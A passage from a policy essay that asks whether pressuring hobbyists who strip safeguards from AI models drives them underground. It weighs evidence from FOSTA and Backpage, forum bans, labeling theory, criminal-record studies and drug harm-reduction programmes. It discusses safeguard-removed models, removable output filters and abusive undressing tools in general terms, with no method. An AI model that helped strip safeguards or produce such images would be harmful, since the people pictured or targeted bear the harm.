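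According to *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, many operators afterward closed or suspended their American sites, while others moved their servers and domain registrations abroad, mainly to Europe. Buyers and sellers spread across many competing sites, including ones for reviewing sex workers and ones for paid dating. Investigators found it harder to collect tips and evidence because of the foreign operators, more complicated payment systems and greater use of social media. The two events came so close together that GAO could not separate their effects.

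Justice Department officials told GAO that most advertisements were still on the ordinary, searchable web after the law passed, because sellers need local customers who can find them. The New Republic was therefore only partly right to conclude from the report that the law had pushed advertisements "to the margins". The authorities could still see the advertisements but had more trouble getting evidence from the companies that published them. A model on a foreign hub could likewise be easy to find while its maker's identity and records were out of reach.

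In 2010 the classified advertising site Craigslist closed its "adult" section under pressure from 17 state attorneys general. Buyers and sellers moved to Backpage, which became the new market leader, so investigators still had one dominant site to watch. Displacement seems to reduce visibility most when the activity scatters, and less when it gathers in one public place such as CivArchive.

FOSTA's supporters said it would help police pursue websites used for trafficking, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021). By March 2021, prosecutors had brought one criminal case under its main new provision. Prosecutors told GAO that the law was new and that older laws on racketeering and money laundering had worked well, though critics took the single case as proof of failure. A law can also deter people without many trials, and some operators did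 shut down.

FOSTA probably harmed people it was not meant to punish. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* summarizes studies suggesting that the law put sex workers at greater risk, because those who lost the sites they used to advertise and share information had to work on the street. These studies concern sex workers' safety, while supporters' case for the law was about trafficking, so both could be right. GAO did not measure whether trafficking rose or fell. Its figures come from federal prosecutions, which partly reflect what prosecutors choose to pursue. The Backpage case is good evidence that closing a dominant site can make investigations harder, but weaker evidence about total harm.

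### Where the comparison breaks down

When half a forum's members leave, there is less to read, fewer people answer and newcomers have less reason to join, but a downloaded model works just as well for one person at home after everyone else has given up the hobby. Kiwi Farms survived because its owner kept backups and spent months restoring it, whereas everyone who downloads a model has a working backup that needs no maintenance. The falls in activity after forum bans are therefore a reasonable guide to what might happen to tutorials, requests and shared improvements, but private use would probably fall by less.

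The rise in hostility may not carry over to hobbyists either. Reddit's moderators restrained members of r/The_Donald, who lost that restraint when they moved. Many hobbyists already share their work in private groups that seldom protect outsiders, so they have less restraint to lose. Toxic language is also a poor measure of the harm a model can do, since a person may use one to write malware or make a fake nude image of a classmate without posting anything toxic.

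The forum studies also best measure moves that stayed visible. This limits their relevance to home fine-tuning, where the displacement argument is mainly about moves out of sight. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose two communities that had moved to public websites, partly because following people into scattered private channels would have raised technical and ethical problems. The Parler study could detect visits to Telegram but not what people wrote there.

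## Does treating people as deviant make them behave worse?

Punishment can make people offend more, mainly when it leaves them with a criminal record. There is much less evidence that disapproval alone has this effect. The bans on Reddit forums raise the question because the members of r/The_Donald who moved to their own site became more hostile there. They had lost their moderators, but they may also have been reacting to being treated as outcasts, as labeling theory in sociology would predict. If that theory is right, stigma could make hobbyists more dangerous even if they never leave the large hubs.

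### From label to habit

Frank Tannenbaum described the process in 1938. A boy does something that he considers fun and his neighbours consider bad. As they quarrel over it, the neighbours go from condemning the act to condemning the boy. Parents keep their children away from him, he notices, and he eventually shares their opinion of him. Tannenbaum called this the "dramatization of evil". He expected it to lead to further offences, according to Triplett and Upton (2021) in *Labeling Theory*.

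Edwin Lemert's *Social Pathology* (1951) distinguished primary deviance, the minor, temporary rule-breaking that almost everyone commits, from secondary deviance. Secondary deviance begins when a person uses deviant behaviour, or a role based on it, "as a means of defense, attack, or adjustment" to problems that other people's reactions have created. Lemert thought this happened gradually, as repeated acts drew stronger reactions until the person embraced the role. A hobbyist who strips one model of its safeguards out of curiosity is at most a primary deviant, but someone who publishes such models to spite critics after months of abuse from them has moved on to secondary deviance.

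Howard Becker's *Outsiders* (1963) made the idea famous, although Becker later acknowledged in *An Introduction to the Danish and Brazilian editions of Outsiders* (2005) that Lemert and Tannenbaum had published similar ideas earlier. Becker argued that an act is deviant only because a group has made a rule against it and applied it to somebody. In his words, "deviant behaviour is behaviour that people so label" (reprinted by The Open University). In his account, a deviant career starts when a person breaks a rule, perhaps by accident, and somebody then catches and labels them. A label as severe as "criminal" becomes a "master status", which outweighs everything else that others know about the person. Finally, the person joins a deviant group, whose members supply reasons and excuses for continuing.

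Labeling people as deviant might make their behavior worse by changing how they see themselves, closing off legitimate opportunities, or pushing them toward deviant peers. Critics in the 1970s objected that many labeled people never offend again and that people respond differently to the same label. They also asked what courts were supposed to do if every response to crime caused more of it.

### When disapproval should backfire

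Deterrence theory predicts the opposite. Punishment makes offending less attractive, so people who are punished should offend less, and so should others who hear about it.

John Braithwaite tried to reconcile the two theories in *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989) by arguing that the effect of disapproval depends on what follows it. In reintegrative shaming, people condemn the act and then take the offender back, through words of forgiveness or a ceremony that ends the person's status as a deviant. The offender keeps ties to law-abiding people and has a reason to listen to them. In stigmatizing shaming, which Triplett and Upton call "disintegrative", few people try to take the offender back, and the offender is more likely to turn to a criminal subculture. A model hub is closer to reintegrative shaming if it deletes a harmful file, explains why and accepts the maker's next upload, and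 closer to stigmatizing shaming if it denounces the maker and bans them for life.

Lawrence Sherman predicted in his defiance theory (1993) that punishment increases offending when the offender thinks it unfair, feels stigmatized by it, feels no shame about the act and has weak ties to society. Punishment deters if none of these conditions holds, and probably has little effect if only some do. Most people will meet only some of the conditions, so the theory implies that defiance should be fairly unusual.

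### Experiments on young offenders

The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assigned young offenders either to formal processing in the justice system or to an alternative, which was simple release or a programme such as family counselling. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg (2010) combined 29 of these experiments, with 7,304 participants, in *Formal System Processing of Juveniles*, a review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of research on social policy. In the table, a negative number means more crime after formal processing.

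| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended, first follow-up | 27 | −0.11 | −0.24 to 0.02 |
| Share who reoffended, longest follow-up | 27 | −0.15 | −0.27 to −0.04 |
| Offences per person | 7 | −0.23 | −0.41 to −0.06 |
| Seriousness of offences | 9 | −0.14 | −0.33 to 0.05 |
| Offences that participants admitted | 5 | −0.15 | −0.40 to 0.10 |

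The effects are in standard deviations, a unit that lets reviewers combine different measures. If 40 percent of the young people kept out of the system reoffended, an effect of −0.15 would mean that about 47 percent of those put through it did. All five averages point towards more crime, but only two are statistically significant. The figures for admitted offences matter because police may watch known delinquents more closely and so catch more of their offences. These figures suggest that behaviour itself got worse, but with five experiments the estimate is imprecise.

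Labeling may explain little of the apparent harm from formal court processing. The effect of processing was −0.16 compared with counselling and other services, and only −0.04 compared with simple release. Neither figure is statistically significant, but the comparison with release is the cleaner test of labeling because neither group received extra help. Part of the apparent harm may instead reflect the benefit of counselling to the comparison group.

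The average also depends heavily on who did the research and when. Twelve experiments by teams from Michigan State University, which had developed its own diversion programme, had an average effect of −0.20, compared with −0.03 for the rest. Studies from before 1990 averaged −0.17 and later ones averaged 0.04, although the later group included two studies with serious design flaws. Published studies found a larger effect than unpublished ones (−0.18 against −0.06), so anyone who read only the journals would overestimate the effect.

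In three experiments limited to first-time offenders, formal processing appeared to reduce crime, with an effect of 0.31. The interval runs from −0.11 to 0.73, so the result could be chance. Processing did the most harm in groups where most participants already had records. This pattern also fits the theory poorly, because a first label ought to change a person's standing more than a fifth label does.

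The Canberra experiments directly tested Braithwaite's theory. Researchers randomly assigned offenders to court or to a conference, where the offender discussed the harm with those affected and was supposed to leave with their acceptance. Petrosino and colleagues included two of these experiments, one on young people who had committed property crimes against individual victims and one on young shoplifters. In the property-crime experiment, a smaller share of those sent to court reoffended, contrary to the theory. The effect was large (0.65) and statistically significant. Yet those sent to court admitted to more offences than those sent to a conference, both in that experiment (−0.23) and among the shoplifters (−0.30). Official counts of offences per person were also slightly lower for the conference group in both experiments. None of these four differences was statistically significant.

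The reviewers left out a third Canberra experiment, on violent offenders under 30, because it included adults. The results of a similar trial in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, tended to favour court over conferences, but more than half of the young people assigned to a conference refused to take part. Braithwaite's distinction is plausible, but these results are too inconsistent to show that reintegrative shaming reduces crime.

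### What a criminal record does

Studies of adults have found much larger effects, especially where the alternative to prosecution or conviction spares a person a record. *Misdemeanor Prosecution* (Agan, Doleac and Harvey, 2021) examined nonviolent minor offences, such as trespassing and petty theft, in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston. Supervisors assigned prosecutors to courtrooms based on availability, and some prosecutors dropped far more cases than others. Defendants therefore faced lenient or strict prosecutors almost at random, so the two groups could be compared almost as in an experiment.

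This method measures the effect on borderline defendants, the roughly 10 percent of the sample whose cases one prosecutor would have dropped and another pursued. Dropping the case cut their chance of a new criminal complaint within two years by 29 percentage points, from about 55 to 26 percent. The gap was still there after six years. A plain comparison of prosecuted and unprosecuted defendants gives a difference of only 10 points, apparently because prosecutors tended to be lenient with people at higher risk of reoffending, such as the young.

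Agan and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the record that prosecution creates. In Massachusetts, a charge that reaches formal arraignment goes into a state database that some employers can consult, even if the defendant is never convicted. For defendants with no previous record, dropping the case reduced the chance of a new complaint by 81 percent. For those who already had a record, the estimates were imprecise, and some suggested that dropping the case led to more complaints. The researchers' explanation is that someone with a clean record has something to protect. This is the part of labeling theory that concerns lost opportunities, and it doesn't require a change in self-image.

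One weakness is that the prosecutor's name was missing in 67 percent of eligible cases, though the result held when the researchers inferred many of the missing names. Another is that a statistical check of the method's assumptions failed in three of the nine courts. But a second test became possible later, when the county's new district attorney adopted a policy of not prosecuting many such offences. Defendants received fewer new complaints over the following year, and reported crime did not appear to rise. The crime finding matters because most studies of labeling follow only people who were punished, so they miss anyone the threat of punishment would have deterred.

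The result for people without records seems to contradict the three experiments on first-time juvenile offenders. Differences between adults and teenagers may partly explain this, since adults looking for work feel the effects of a record sooner. The Suffolk County study is also much larger than those experiments, so it is the better guide to how adult hobbyists would behave.

Florida judges can sentence a defendant to probation for a felony but withhold the formal finding of guilt, so the person keeps their civil rights and can lawfully avoid the label of "felon". *Labeling of Convicted Felons and Its Consequences for Recidivism* (Chiricos, Barrick and colleagues, 2007) examined 95,919 defendants for whom judges had this choice. According to Florida State University's *When criminal label closes doors, felons more likely to re-offend*, judges withheld the label from about 60 percent, and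 those who received it were more likely to commit a new offence within two years. The label had a stronger effect on women, on white people and on those first convicted after the age of 30. The researchers suggest that these groups had a greater stake in conforming. However, judges chose who got the label and may have spared defendants who looked less likely to reoffend.

Mueller-Smith and Schnepel (2020), in *Diversion in the Criminal Justice System*, avoided that problem by using two abrupt changes in how often courts in Harris County, Texas offered first-time felony defendants diversion, a way to avoid a conviction. Diversion halved reoffending and raised employment by nearly 50 percent over ten years. The rise in employment is consistent with the idea that a record does harm by shutting people out of work.

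Punishment that leaves no lasting record can reduce reoffending. Agan and colleagues cite several studies in which penalties for driving offences reduced later violations, and note that these offences don't usually lead to a criminal record. The evidence on drink-driving is less clear. Knoth and Ruback followed 34,315 first-time drink-drivers in Pennsylvania and found fewer rearrests over four years among those who entered a rehabilitation programme than among those with a conviction. But the people in the programme were older and had less serious histories, which may explain some of the difference.

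Removing a label does not reliably undo the damage. The Cato Institute (2024) summarizes research on people whose felony records had been reduced. In one experiment, researchers told only some of them about the change and found no detectable difference in employment. Employment rose by 12 percent among people who had probably applied for the reduction themselves, but they may have applied because they were already looking for a job. The experiment measured work and taxes, so it can't show whether the news changed behaviour in other ways.

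### Self-image and company

Researchers have had more trouble showing that a label changes what people think of themselves. Triplett and Upton describe a study by Bernburg and Krohn (2003), who followed 605 young men in Rochester, New York, for nine years. Those who had contact with the police or juvenile courts were less likely to finish high school, which made them less likely to find work and more likely to offend as adults. School and work explained only part of the link between early contact and adult offending. In a later study of the same city, Bernburg and colleagues found that young people who had been through the juvenile system were more likely to join a gang afterwards. Both findings fit the theory, but neither study assigned police contact at random, and a teenager who is already getting involved with a gang is more likely to meet the police.

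Paul Hirschfield's interviews (2008) with 20 young people from very poor neighbourhoods offer some evidence against a labelling effect. The interviewees had been arrested an average of 5.7 times, but arrest was so common there that it did little to anyone's reputation. Their families stood by them, their friends had often been arrested too, and their view of themselves hardly changed. Twenty interviews can't establish how common this is, but they suggest that a label hurts most when it comes from people whose opinion matters to the person labelled.

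### How much of this applies to hobbyists

An arrest labels a named person, whereas criticism of home fine-tuning is mostly aimed at files, hosts or a loosely defined crowd, and many hobbyists publish under pseudonyms. Someone who reads that makers of "uncensored" models are "bad guys" can close the page or open a new account without neighbours or employers finding out. Tannenbaum's process may therefore not begin. It is more likely to affect people who publish under their own names, as Kilcher and Hartford did, or who have spent years building a reputation under a pseudonym.

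A changed self-image is the least likely consequence. Like the young people Hirschfield interviewed, makers of safeguard-stripped models can have friends who see nothing shameful in what they do. A community can also adopt a hostile label with pride, as hackers did when they kept their name after newspapers began using it to mean criminals. The name of Weidmann's tool, Heretic, lets its users see themselves proudly as dissenters. Such pride protects people from shame, but it could also make them dismiss a reasonable objection as persecution. Nobody has measured either effect among hobbyists.

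The evidence that labeling people makes them behave worse by taking away opportunities is strongest in criminal justice, and the parallel with the hobby is weak. A critical article does not create a record in a state database. Most of the creators Kang and colleagues interviewed had other jobs, so people like them would rarely lose their living if they lost a hub account. Losing an account would matter more to makers who depend on sales, some of whom already take paid orders through other sites. The parallel would be much closer if legislators made it a crime to share a model stripped of its safeguards and prosecutors charged harmless first-time offenders. Many of those defendants would have clean records, and the Suffolk County results suggest that prosecuting people like them can backfire.

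The worry that people will join deviant groups is more realistic when a hub expels them than when outsiders criticize them. A banned maker who still wants an audience may join a forum that trades abusive images, much as the young men in Rochester ended up in gangs. But many hobbyists who leave a hub would go to private groups of friends or colleagues, most of which have no particular interest in hurting outsiders.

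Sherman's conditions lead to a similar conclusion. An illustrator whom critics lump together with makers of fake nude images would probably think this unfair, feel stigmatized and see no reason for shame. Uneven enforcement, such as Hugging Face's removal of one GLM-5.3 model but not its siblings, makes a complaint of unfairness easier to believe. But the illustrator has strong ties to society through a job, family and friends, so the fourth condition isn't met and the theory predicts little change. AI Dungeon's players had more reason than most to feel wronged by its filter, but nothing suggests that they began to write worse things out of spite.

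Pressure can drive hobbyists out of sight without making them worse people. The most useful account of this comes from Bruce Link and colleagues, who studied people with psychiatric diagnoses in the 1980s. They argued that people learn early in life how others treat the mentally ill, so those who later need treatment expect rejection even if nobody has rejected them. Some then keep the treatment secret, some withdraw from people who might reject them, and others speak openly and try to change minds. Similarly, the creator who was uneasy about being seen on Civitai had a motive for secrecy although nobody had accused him of anything, while Hartford responded openly by publishing a rebuttal.

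Even vague criticism of a whole hobby could produce this kind of secrecy, because no particular person has to be accused. Link's work therefore applies to hobbyists better than the studies of arrest do. But it mainly predicts harm to the person who hides or withdraws, and provides little evidence about danger to anyone else.

Labeling could still change the break-even calculation, which assumed that hobbyists who stay on the hubs behave as they always did. Suppose instead that each of them becomes s times as harmful. With d the share who quit, m the share who move and k the change in harm per mover, total harm is then

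(1 − d − m)s + mk

Suppose s rises from 1 by a sixth, about the same as the increase from 40 to 47 percent in the juvenile example. In the earlier case where 30 percent quit, 10 percent move and k is 2, total harm is then 0.90 instead of 0.80, still below the original level of 1. If only 5 percent quit and 20 percent move, total harm falls only if k is below about 0.6, so movers would have to become much less harmful than before.

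A rise of a sixth is probably too high an estimate for online criticism, which is milder than a court case, and s could just as well be below 1. After Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, a forum where members abused people, those who stayed on the site became much less hateful, as deterrence theory would predict. Reddit had let them keep their accounts, so they could still take part in the rest of the site.

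## What do harm-reduction programmes show about tolerating a risky practice?

Programmes that help people inject drugs more safely have probably reduced HIV infections, but researchers still dispute their effect on overdose deaths. These programmes are the best-studied alternative to pressuring people to stop a risky practice. They offer equipment, advice and medical help to people who keep injecting, even though much of society condemns it. Unlike drug use, which mainly harms the user, a misused AI model mainly harms other people, so the programmes are an uncertain guide to home fine-tuning.

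### How the programmes work

Needle exchanges give out sterile needles and syringes and often collect used ones. HIV and hepatitis C spread through shared injecting equipment, so a clean needle makes an injection safer without changing the drug. The first exchanges opened in the 1980s in response to HIV. They now operate from fixed sites, pharmacies, vans and vending machines.

At a supervised consumption site, people take drugs they bought elsewhere while trained staff watch. An opioid overdose kills by suppressing breathing, and staff can respond at once with oxygen and naloxone, a medicine that reverses the overdose. Other programmes give people naloxone to carry.

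These services also bring staff into regular contact with people who might otherwise avoid officials. Clients return when they run out of needles, so staff learn which drugs they are taking and can suggest treatment. Results vary. *Estimated Drug Overdose Deaths Averted by North America's First Medically-Supervised Safer Injection Facility* cites evaluations of Vancouver's site that found more people entering treatment, less injecting in public and less sharing of syringes. But Packham (2022) reports in *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* that only 1 percent of clients at an exchange in Portsmouth, Ohio, accepted a referral. They may not have wanted treatment, or may have been unable to pay for it or find a place.

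Packham, an economist, starts from a simple model in which total harm is the number of users multiplied by the average harm to each. Safer use lowers the average but may also encourage more use. Suppose a programme cuts the harm of each use by a share h, and use then rises by a share u. Total harm, which was 1, becomes

(1 + u)(1 − h)

Total harm falls only if the proportional rise in use, u, is less than h/(1 − h), where h is the proportional fall in harm per use. If each use becomes a third less harmful, use can rise by half before the benefit disappears, but if the reduction is only a tenth, a rise of about 11 percent cancels it.

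### Needle exchange and HIV

*Effectiveness of needle and syringe Programmes in people who inject drugs* (Fernandes, Cary and colleagues, 2017) brings together 13 reviews covering 133 relevant studies. The table gives the main pooled results. A figure below 1 means fewer infections among people with better access to clean needles.

| Comparison | Infection | Relative risk or odds | 95% confidence interval |
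|---|---|---|---|
| More against less use of exchanges, 10 studies | HIV | 0.66 | 0.43 to 1.01 |
| The same, higher-quality studies only | HIV | 0.42 | 0.22 to 0.81 |
| Use of exchanges, 7 North American studies | Hepatitis C | 1.62 | 1.04 to 2.52 |
| A clean needle for every injection, 3 British studies | Hepatitis C | 0.48 | 0.25 to 0.93 |
| The same plus substitute medication such as methadone | Hepatitis C | 0.21 | 0.08 to 0.52 |

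The main HIV estimate is a reduction of about a third, though the confidence interval just includes no effect. Almost all the studies were observational, and the review that produced the estimate rated the evidence as low quality. The results for hepatitis C conflict. One likely reason is that people also catch it from shared cookers, filters and water, even when their needles are clean.

Another reason is that needle exchanges attract people who were already at high risk. In the 1990s, studies in Montreal and Vancouver found that people who used exchanges were more likely to contract HIV than those who didn't. Many of them injected cocaine, which people inject more often than heroin, and the exchanges limited how many needles each person could have. Pharmacies also sold clean needles, so the exchanges may have drawn mainly the most marginalized users. Studies done after both cities expanded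 their needle supply no longer found the higher risk among exchange users. The same bias could affect judgements of model hubs, since a hub that keeps risky makers will look worse than one that expels them, whatever the effect on total harm.

An HIV outbreak in Scott County, Indiana is the usual example of what can happen without a syringe exchange. *Community Outbreak of HIV Infection Linked to Injection Drug Use of Oxymorphone* (Conrad, Bradley and colleagues, 2015) describes a rural county that normally reported fewer than five HIV cases a year. Officials began investigating 11 cases on January 23, 2015, and had diagnosed 135 by April 21. Most were in one community, where people were sharing syringes to inject oxymorphone, a prescription opioid. *Harm reduction in the USA* reports 181 infections for the year in a population of 23,744, or about one resident in 130. Indiana prohibited syringe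 exchange at the time and legalized it afterwards.

*Urgent need to expand syringe services programs in South Carolina and beyond*, an article that campaigns for more exchanges, credits an emergency exchange with helping to contain Indiana's HIV outbreak. That is plausible, but investigators were also finding and diagnosing people, so it is hard to say how much the exchange contributed. Outbreaks can also happen where exchanges are widely used. In 2018, health officials in Seattle's county diagnosed 14 related HIV infections among homeless people who injected drugs and their sexual partners. According to *Outbreak of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection Among Heterosexual Persons...*, the county's exchanges had supplied more than 7 million syringes the year before, and 79 percent of people who injected drugs there said they used the exchanges. Still, this outbreak was less than a tenth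 the size of Indiana's, even though Seattle's county has far more people.

### Supervised sites and overdose deaths

Vancouver opened North America's first supervised injecting site in September 2003. In *Reduction in overdose mortality...* (2011), Marshall, Milloy and colleagues used coroners' records to locate all 290 accidental deaths from illegal drugs in the city between 2001 and 2005. They compared the area within 500 metres of the site, where most of its daily users lived, with the rest of Vancouver.

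The death rate near the site fell by 35 percent, from 253.8 to 165.1 per 100,000 person-years. Elsewhere it fell by 9.3 percent, which could easily be chance. There were 56 deaths near the site in the 33 months before it opened and 33 in the 27 months after, or about six fewer a year. Because these numbers are small, the confidence interval for the 35 percent fall runs from zero to 57.7 percent. The researchers found that methadone treatment had not grown faster near the site, and they saw no sign that deaths had moved to other districts.

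Supervision alone probably can't explain a fall that large. Garipy, Prowse and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality*, report that only 5 percent of injections in the neighbourhood took place at the site in the early 2000s. If those injections carried an average risk, making them all safe would have cut deaths by about 5 percent. The site may also have attracted the people most likely to overdose, or taught them habits they kept at home, and other changes in the neighbourhood or chance may have contributed to the fall.

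Garipy and colleagues reviewed six later studies, all Canadian. The two with the strongest designs compared areas with and without sites in British Columbia and Ontario and found no significant effect on deaths. A study of four cities in Alberta found about six fewer deaths a month in Edmonton and no change in Lethbridge, but it had no comparison group. Reviews disagree about Sydney's site, which opened in 2001. Garipy and colleagues report no change in local deaths, while *The effectiveness of substance use interventions for homeless and vulnerably housed persons* reports a fall from four deaths a month to one in the immediate vicinity.

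The sites save people who overdose inside them. Canadian sites responded to more than 60,000 overdoses between 2017 and 2024, and nobody died on the premises. But in Ontario they cover less than 1 percent of the occasions when people risk an overdose, and most fatal overdoses happen at home, when the person is alone. A service that makes each use much safer can have little effect on total deaths if most use takes place elsewhere. The same problem would limit any safety measure on a model hub, because so much fine-tuning happens on private machines.

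### Does safer use lead to more use?

Packham's study is the strongest evidence that needle exchange can backfire. She compared changes in 79 American counties, where 86 exchanges opened between 2009 and 2016, with changes in counties that had none. In her preferred estimate, HIV diagnoses fell by about 15 percent, or one a year per county, while opioid deaths rose by 21.6 percent, or about three a year per county. If both figures are right, the exchanges did more harm than good.

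Packham tried 105 variations of the calculation. All showed more opioid deaths, and 76 were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The increase was largest in rural counties and came mostly from exchanges that opened after 2012, as fentanyl, a synthetic opioid up to 50 times as strong as heroin, was spreading. She suggests that free supplies made injecting cheaper and that exchanges introduced users to one another and to stronger drugs. Emergency visits and arrests for possession also rose, but she had no direct measure of drug use.

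In *Study claiming SSPs increase overdoses overlooks nuances of real world drug environments*, a critique for the R Street Institute think tank, McKenna argues that fentanyl may explain the deaths. Fentanyl reached different places at different times, and local health workers may have opened exchanges because they saw it coming. Packham's comparison accounts for statewide changes in a given year, but not for fentanyl reaching one county before its neighbour. Before the exchanges opened, deaths were not rising faster in the counties that opened them, which is some evidence for Packham's interpretation. But this evidence can't separate the effect of an exchange from that of fentanyl if both arrived in the same year.

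McKenna also objects that the study left out exchanges that had closed and had no details of what each one offered. Those details matter because an exchange without naloxone could hardly have prevented overdoses. The complaint that some counties already had unofficial exchanges is weaker, because those exchanges would more likely hide an effect than create a false one. The paper's national total looks wrong. It attributes over 6,000 drug deaths to the exchanges, but four extra deaths a year in each of 79 counties would come to about 2,500 over eight years, even if every exchange had opened at the start. The county-level finding does not depend on that total, and nobody has settled whether the finding is correct.

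There had already been a similar argument about the opioid antidote naloxone. In a 2018 working paper, *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, the economists Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee considered whether easier access to naloxone creates moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks with opioids because an antidote limits the consequences. Siegel (2022), in *Blame Overdoses on Syringe Programs?*, dismissed Packham's study as a repeat of theirs and said it contradicts 30 years of data. Packham cites their paper as evidence that laws widening access to naloxone did not curb opioid use. But naloxone is meant to prevent deaths, and it can do so even if opioid use stays the same or rises. If it halved the chance that an overdose was fatal, overdoses would have to double before deaths returned to their old level.

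The evidence on deaths mostly favours naloxone distribution. *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths* describes a Massachusetts study that compared communities by how many people they had trained to use naloxone. Death rates were 27 percent lower in communities that had trained some people than in those that had trained none, and 46 percent lower in those that had trained more. The study was not randomized, but a larger programme would be expected to have a larger effect if the training worked. *Evaluation of a large-scale health department naloxone distribution program* reports less clear results from Hamilton County, where opioid deaths fell from 679 in the two years before the programme to 609 in the next two, but the typical monthly number did not differ significantly.

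### Oregon and British Columbia change course

Decriminalization is a different kind of tolerance, which removes a penalty and perhaps some stigma but does not by itself make any dose safer. Oregon's voters approved it in 2020, but the state made possession of small amounts of hard drugs a crime again in 2024. In January 2023, British Columbia began a three-year trial that let adults carry up to 2.5 grams of certain drugs. The province hoped that people would seek help if they no longer feared arrest. WTOP's *British Columbia ending its 3-year drug decriminalization pilot project* (2026) reports that the province's health minister, Josie Osborne, let the trial expire in January 2026 because it "hasn't delivered the results" officials wanted.

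Critics blamed the trial for public disorder and for failing to curb overdoses, according to Lethbridge Herald's *B.C. to end drug decriminalization project, after 'challenging' three-year-experiment* (2026). Overdose deaths in the province reached a record in 2023, but Osborne told Radio NL that this was hard to attribute to any single factor. JURIST's *British Columbia's failed drug decriminalization pilot program leaves toxic crisis unresolved* argues that the policy never had enough time or proper implementation.

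Both reversals were political decisions, so they don't show whether the policies worked. They are evidence that the public may stop supporting tolerance before researchers can establish its effects. British Columbia's experience also gives reason to doubt that reducing stigma is enough to bring people forward. Needle exchanges give people a practical reason to come back, whereas a change in the law leaves them to seek help on their own.

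### OxyContin and the switch to heroin

Making a drug harder to misuse can push people towards a more dangerous one. OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours. People who crushed the pills could get the whole dose at once. In August 2010, OxyContin's maker, Purdue Pharma, switched to shipping a version that turned gummy when crushed.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, report that misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014, while deaths involving heroin more than tripled, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. To separate the new pill's effect from other changes, the researchers compared states where OxyContin misuse had been more common with states where it had been less common. Heroin deaths followed nearly the same course in both groups before 2010, but afterwards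 rose most where misuse had been highest. Extending this pattern to the whole country, the researchers estimate that the new pill caused as much as 80 percent of the rise in heroin deaths up to 2013.

Monthly figures support the link. In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) found that heroin deaths began climbing in September 2010, one month after the reformulation. The increase was largest in states where people had used the most oxycodone and heroin was already established.

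There are other explanations. *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle* points out that heroin was becoming cheaper, purer and more plentiful at the time. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids...* cites research that dates the move to heroin before 2010. Both trends probably contributed, but neither easily explains so sharp a change in that month. The 80 percent figure is less certain than the timing, because it assumes that differences between states can account for a national trend.

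Neither study found that the new pill increased overdose deaths overall. Evans and colleagues conclude that the pill led to one heroin death for each opioid death it prevented. In terms of the break-even calculation, the added harm from people who switched to heroin roughly cancelled the benefit from everyone else. That is still a bad result for a measure meant to save lives, and death counts leave out other harms, such as infections from injecting. Both studies also cover only the first few years, so if fewer people started misusing pills later on, the studies would miss most of that benefit.

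A small survey cited by Alpert and colleagues suggests why so little was gained. Among 153 OxyContin users, 33 percent had replaced it with other drugs, and 70 percent of those had chosen heroin. Only 3 percent had given up drugs. At those rates, pressure does more harm than good if switching makes people more than about 9 percent more likely to come to harm. However, the survey covered people in treatment, who were probably more dependent than the average user and less able to stop.

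Unlike these users, hobbyists who stop fine-tuning do not go into withdrawal. Street heroin is also a different and more lethal product than a pill of known strength, whereas a model downloaded from an archive is usually the same file that was on the hub. The closest parallel would be a novelist who wants a model that can describe a murder, and who might download one with no safeguards if hubs removed every moderately permissive model.

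### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Needle exchange works because its clients don't want to get HIV, which gives most of them good reason to use a clean needle when staff offer one. The maker of a tool that digitally undresses people in photographs has no such reason to be careful, because the harm falls on the person pictured. A harm-reduction programme also has no safer version to offer, because the harmful image is what the customer wants.

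The contrast is only partial, because drug use also harms people other than the user. Drug users can infect their partners, and *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates...* examines some ways addiction affects other people. The complaint about disorder in British Columbia was also about effects on others. Some hobbyists cause harm by accident and would prefer not to. The creators Kang and colleagues interviewed, for instance, recognized the harm that some image models do. A host shares an aim with people like these and can build on it, much as a needle exchange does with drug users.

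Consent is a harder problem. A person who injects heroin has at least some say in the risk, though addiction limits it, but a schoolgirl has no say in whether a classmate makes a fake nude image of her. A host that left an abusive tool online to stay in touch with its maker would be risking her safety. Her harm and the drug user's would count equally in the break-even calculation, but a policy-maker can reasonably accept more risk on behalf of people who choose it than on behalf of those who don't.

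Contact is still useful despite this difference, because whether people stay in contact depends on what they need, not on who gets hurt. Makers who want storage, an audience or technical help have a reason to keep returning to a hub, and a host that talks with them can learn about new techniques and give warnings. Contact is least likely with someone who already has the file and wants nothing more. Even when contact happens, it may not change behaviour, as the referrals in Portsmouth show.

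Information can also reduce harm to others if the person receiving it cares about them. A maker who learns that a model readily produces sexual images of real people can retrain it or keep it private. But the same information helps someone looking for such a model. Similarly, some drug users shared methods online for getting around the new OxyContin's protections by baking, freezing or soaking the pills.

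Safer defaults, meaning protections that apply unless someone removes them, depend less on people's motives. An output filter that is already switched on can protect strangers from a careless or lazy user. It won't stop someone determined to cause harm, but the effort of removing it may discourage casual misuse. OxyContin's new pill was also a safer default, and it reduced misuse of that drug, but the benefit disappeared because heroin was readily available. Similarly, a filter on one popular tool may achieve little if an unfiltered copy is easy to get.

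Supplying better undressing models would not reduce harm in the way that clean needles make injecting less dangerous, because a better model produces a more convincing fake. Supervision is also much less useful. Staff at an injecting site can let a dangerous injection go ahead because they can usually revive the person if it goes wrong. A host that sees someone making an abusive image has to stop it from being made, because nobody can reliably get the image back once it has spread through a school.

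## How did hackers go from suspects to security researchers?

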